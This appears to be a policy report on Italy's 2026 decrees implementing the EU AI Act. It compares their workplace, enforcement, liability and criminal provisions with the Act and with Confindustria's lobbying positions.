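Confindustria wanted the government to use its delegated powers under Law 132/2025 to bring Italian law back to the risk-based approach. The government issued two decrees in autumn 2026. Legislative Decree 160/2026, on policing and liability, has been in force since 30 September, and Legislative Decree 179/2026, on the authorities, training and work, since 23 October. The new criminal offences follow the AI Act's risk categories, but the workplace rules mostly do not. The workplace rules also applied to employers before the comparable EU duties did.

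The cabinet approved the first drafts on 10 June 2026. In a press release (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026), the government described them as consistent with the AI Act and free of overlaps with it, much as it had described the original bill. It sent the draft of Decree 179 to Parliament on 3 July. In a covering letter printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the minister asked the committees to start at once, although AgID, ACN, the data protection authority and the regions had not yet given their opinions. The data protection authority gave its opinion on 14 July, in Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026).

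Confindustria does not appear to have published comments on either draft (numbers 418 and 421 in Parliament). It may have spoken to the ministries privately, but nothing on record links any provision of the decrees to Confindustria.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

While the Italian drafts were in Parliament, the EU postponed many of the duties they were meant to help enforce. The regulation that did this, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dates from 8 July 2026, according to *Osservatorio 2 2026* (2026), a collection of academic legal notes. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start.

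The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The ban on reading employees' emotions from their faces, which took effect in February 2025, still applies.

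Informamolise's *Con l’Intelligenza Artificiale, il lavoro è più esposto* (2026), an article on a regional news site, warned that the change could leave firms with fewer constraints and workers with less protection. Decree 179 provides some of that protection in Italy. Italian companies that evaluate staff with AI have had to follow the decree since October 2026, more than 13 months before the AI Act's duties for such systems begin.

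This is the kind of national burden Confindustria had warned about, though part of it predates the 2026 decrees. EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018, and the 1997 decree on informing workers already applied.

### Who enforces the AI Act, and with what penalties

The enforcement provisions of Decree 179 add little to companies' obligations, and in the draft they applied only to the firms and people the AI Act already covers. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a legal commentary on the published decree, describes the same division of tasks as the draft.

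AgID and ACN keep the roles they had under Law 132/2025 and gain detailed powers. The draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, lets AgID audit the bodies that certify AI systems and suspend or revoke their status. ACN can demand information from developers and inspect them remotely or on site, without notice if necessary. ACN can also check tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

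Other regulators cover particular uses. The Bank of Italy and the other financial regulators keep their role for high-risk systems in finance, such as software used to decide whether a customer gets a loan. The data protection authority covers sensitive uses in policing, border control, justice and elections. For an ordinary manufacturer that buys a hiring tool, the main AI authority is ACN.

Confindustria had asked for clear boundaries between AgID and ACN. The draft partly meets this request by allowing the committee that coordinates them to issue common guidance on their agreements. The draft has a firmer procedure for products that fall under two sets of rules. Software that reads medical scans, for example, is both an AI system and a medical device, so ACN and the medical device authority inspect it together. If they disagree about who is responsible, the enterprise ministry calls a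 technical meeting. The draft has no similar procedure for disputes between AgID and ACN, but they have less to dispute because AgID supervises certifiers and ACN supervises systems.

In June the Consiglio dei Ministri announced lower maximum fines than the AI Act's, the opposite of gold-plating. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The Italian fines are adjusted to each firm's responsibility in the supply chain, so a tile manufacturer that misuses a hiring tool could face a smaller fine than a developer that sold it untested. Neither can be fined for breaching a high-risk duty until that duty applies.

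The draft decree also regulates test environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. The draft creates an Italian one for AI and keeps the existing one for financial technology. Taking part is voluntary and not limited to high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaches of the Act during the test, but must still compensate anyone it harms. Small firms that cannot afford specialist lawyers probably have the most to gain.

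### New duties for employers

Articles 41 and 42 of Decree 179 contain the workplace rules. *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (Coinlabs, 2026) describes them in the most detail, but it appeared on a financial news site that warns its articles may be AI-generated. The government's June press release confirms the main rules on decisions about workers, but this report relies on Coinlabs for the details of the risk assessment and the recruitment exception.

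The decree requires employers to assess the risks of AI that affects the organisation or pace of work, how people carry out their tasks, or decisions relevant to safety. This clearly covers software that sets the pace in a warehouse and almost certainly excludes a spelling checker. A chatbot that drafts letters is a less clear case, because it changes how office staff do their jobs. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, but it does not require most private employers to make this kind of assessment.

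The new assessment is part of the one that a 2008 decree already requires for health and safety at work, so the duty is a smaller change than it looks. That decree covers all risks to workers, so a careful employer should have considered warehouse software already. The new rule removes any doubt about this and will probably mean more paperwork. Employers must also inform and train workers about the specific risks of the AI they work with and the protective measures in place. The AI Act's original training duty was about understanding AI in general, and it applied only to staff who operate or use AI.

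Decree 179 also requires a human to make the final decision on hiring and on changing or ending an employment relationship, including disciplinary measures and performance evaluations. That person must have real and independent power to decide, so a manager who automatically approves the software's recommendations is unlikely to meet this requirement. EU data protection law allows some fully automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, but under the decree a worker's consent does not remove the need for a human decision.

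This rule also covers systems that are not high-risk and methods that do not use AI, such as a simple formula that dismisses every salesperson who misses a target. But the AI Act usually classes AI systems that employers use to evaluate or dismiss people as high-risk. Confindustria's argument about proportionality has little force here because the rule mostly affects uses that the EU also considers high-risk.

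Under an exception for recruitment, searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final decision on hiring, even if it prevents someone from reaching the next stage. A program that ranks and rejects applicants by itself can therefore operate without breaching Article 41, although the AI Act treats it as high-risk. Here Italian law is more lenient than a risk-based approach would suggest. Applicants keep their rights under EU data protection law, and employers will have to follow the AI Act's rules on such programs from December 2027. The government's June press release does not mention the exception, so it may have been added later. Employers benefit from it, but there is no evidence that Confindustria requested it.

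A worker can ask for a comprehensible explanation of a decision, including AI's role in it and the main factors behind it. The AI Act has a similar right, but only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems. If an employer breaks the rule on human decisions, the dismissal or other measure is void, meaning it has no legal effect. The June press release mentioned this consequence only for dismissals. In Italy a void dismissal normally leads to reinstatement with back pay, whatever the size of the company, so it could cost a small firm more than a modest fine.

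Decree 179 is less clear about how much employers must tell workers in advance. According to Coinlabs, employers must meet the information duties cited in the decree before processing starts. The June press release said these duties came from existing law. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* summarises the duty as telling staff about systems that affect decisions. That summary supports the narrow reading of the 2025 law, under which an employer need not tell workers about a spelling checker.

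The table compares the main new rules with the AI Act.

| Italian rule | Which systems it covers | Did the AI Act already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform workers in advance | Systems that affect decisions about them, high-risk or not | Only for high-risk systems |
| Assess risks to workers | Any AI that affects work organisation, pace, methods or safety | Not for most private employers |
| Train workers on specific risks | The same systems | Partly |
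| Leave the final decision to a person | All automated processing, except candidate selection | Partly, through human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Explain decisions on request | Not limited to high-risk systems | Only for certain high-risk systems |
| Treat unlawful decisions as void | All automated processing, except candidate selection | No |
| Presume that a breach caused the harm | No stated limit to high-risk systems | No |
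| Punish missing safety measures as a crime | High-risk systems only | No, though it requires the measures themselves |

The workplace duties that go beyond the AI Act are probably compatible with it, because the Act lets member states give workers more protection. An employer might have more success arguing in an Italian court that the government exceeded the powers Parliament delegated to it. The title of Decree 179 mentions only training and the authorities' powers, not dismissals. The title does not settle the question, but a judge could ask the Constitutional Court whether Parliament had authorised the rule on dismissals.

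The June package also linked professionals' fair pay to the AI Act risk class of the AI they use, a purpose the EU never intended for those classes. It gave ministries twelve months to update the fee rules. The risk class of a system may therefore affect what companies pay their lawyers or accountants.

### Liability and criminal law

Decree 160 makes it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Normally, a person who claims compensation must prove that someone else broke a duty and that this caused them harm. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, the decree presumes that the breach caused the harm.

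Suppose a developer skips a required bias test on a hiring program, and the program rejects a qualified applicant. Under the presumption, the court assumes that the missing test led to the rejection. The applicant would otherwise have to prove this, which is very hard from outside the company. The developer presumably has to disprove the connection, for instance by showing that the applicant lacked a compulsory licence. The applicant can also get access to the system's technical documentation, sue in a court near home, and claim directly from the company's insurer.

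The AI Act contains no such presumption. The European Commission proposed a similar one in 2022, in a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. A newer EU directive on defective products covers software and includes some presumptions of causation, but member states do not have to apply it until 9 December 2026, and it covers fewer kinds of harm than the Italian rule.

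The size of the burden depends on which breaches count. Law 132/2025 required the government to take account of the AI Act's classification of systems when it changed the burden of proof. If only breaches of the AI Act count, the developer of a spam filter faces little risk of such claims, because the Act imposes almost no duties on it. If breaches of Italian workplace rules also count, many more companies could face them.

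The criminal provisions are much closer to what Confindustria wanted. A new Article 437-bis of the criminal code punishes anyone who fails to adopt the safety or human oversight measures required for high-risk systems, if this endangers life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers state security. Parliament had allowed the government to create such a crime for AI systems in general, provided that the failure caused a concrete danger, but the government limited it to high-risk systems.

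The EU's delay makes the new crime hard to apply for now, because many of the measures for high-risk systems are not yet compulsory. A prosecutor would struggle to convict an engineer for omitting something the law did not yet require. Only individuals, such as managers and engineers, can be imprisoned, but a company can be fined under Legislative Decree 231/2001 for certain crimes its managers commit in its interest. NT+ Lavoro advises firms in a headline to update their compliance models under that decree, but the headline does not establish that the decree covers Article 437-bis.

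### The unused delegation on AI training

The government seems not to have used Article 16, the delegation on AI training that Confindustria disliked most. The draft of Decree 179 cites only Article 24 as its basis, and Studio Cataldi gives the same basis for the final decree. The deadline under Article 16 was 10 October 2026, two days after the government published Decree 179. The government's power to write these rules has lapsed unless it sent Parliament another draft in time to get an extension.

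The draft's chapter on business information about "data, algorithms and mathematical methods" covers the same three things as Article 16, but it protects companies instead of restricting them. According to Studio Cataldi, it extends trade-secret protection to the components used to train algorithms. A developer that keeps its training data confidential could, for example, take action against a former employee who gives the data to a competitor.

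Confindustria therefore avoided new national duties on training, at least for now, but it didn't get the guidance it had wanted in 2025 on when companies may train AI on personal data. The two decrees may also conflict in court. The rejected applicant in the earlier example would want the technical documentation under Decree 160, the developer could reply that part of it is a trade secret under Decree 179, and judges would have to decide how much the applicant may see.

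### Confindustria's figures on AI adoption

In July 2026 Confindustria's president, Emanuele Orsini, said that the share of Italian firms using AI had doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. Almost 60% of the firms that had not invested in AI named a lack of skills as the main obstacle.

These figures support Confindustria's requests for training more strongly than its complaints about regulation. Adoption grew quickly while Parliament was debating the bill and the first parts of the AI Act were taking effect. It might have grown faster with fewer rules, but most of the firms that held back gave a reason other than regulation. The figures also predate both decrees, so they cannot show whether the new duties deter anyone.

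However, a firm's skills affect how easily it can comply with regulation. A firm with 36 employees and nobody who understands AI will find it hard to choose a useful system, assess its risks or explain its decisions to a worker. A large company can meet the same duties more easily because it can give them to its existing legal and safety staff.

The June package included training for adults and a larger role for AI in technical colleges, which could help with the shortage. Its most visible spending, €100 million for training teachers, was mainly for protecting pupils from digital addiction and other online risks, so it will do little in the short term for manufacturers that cannot find staff to run their AI.
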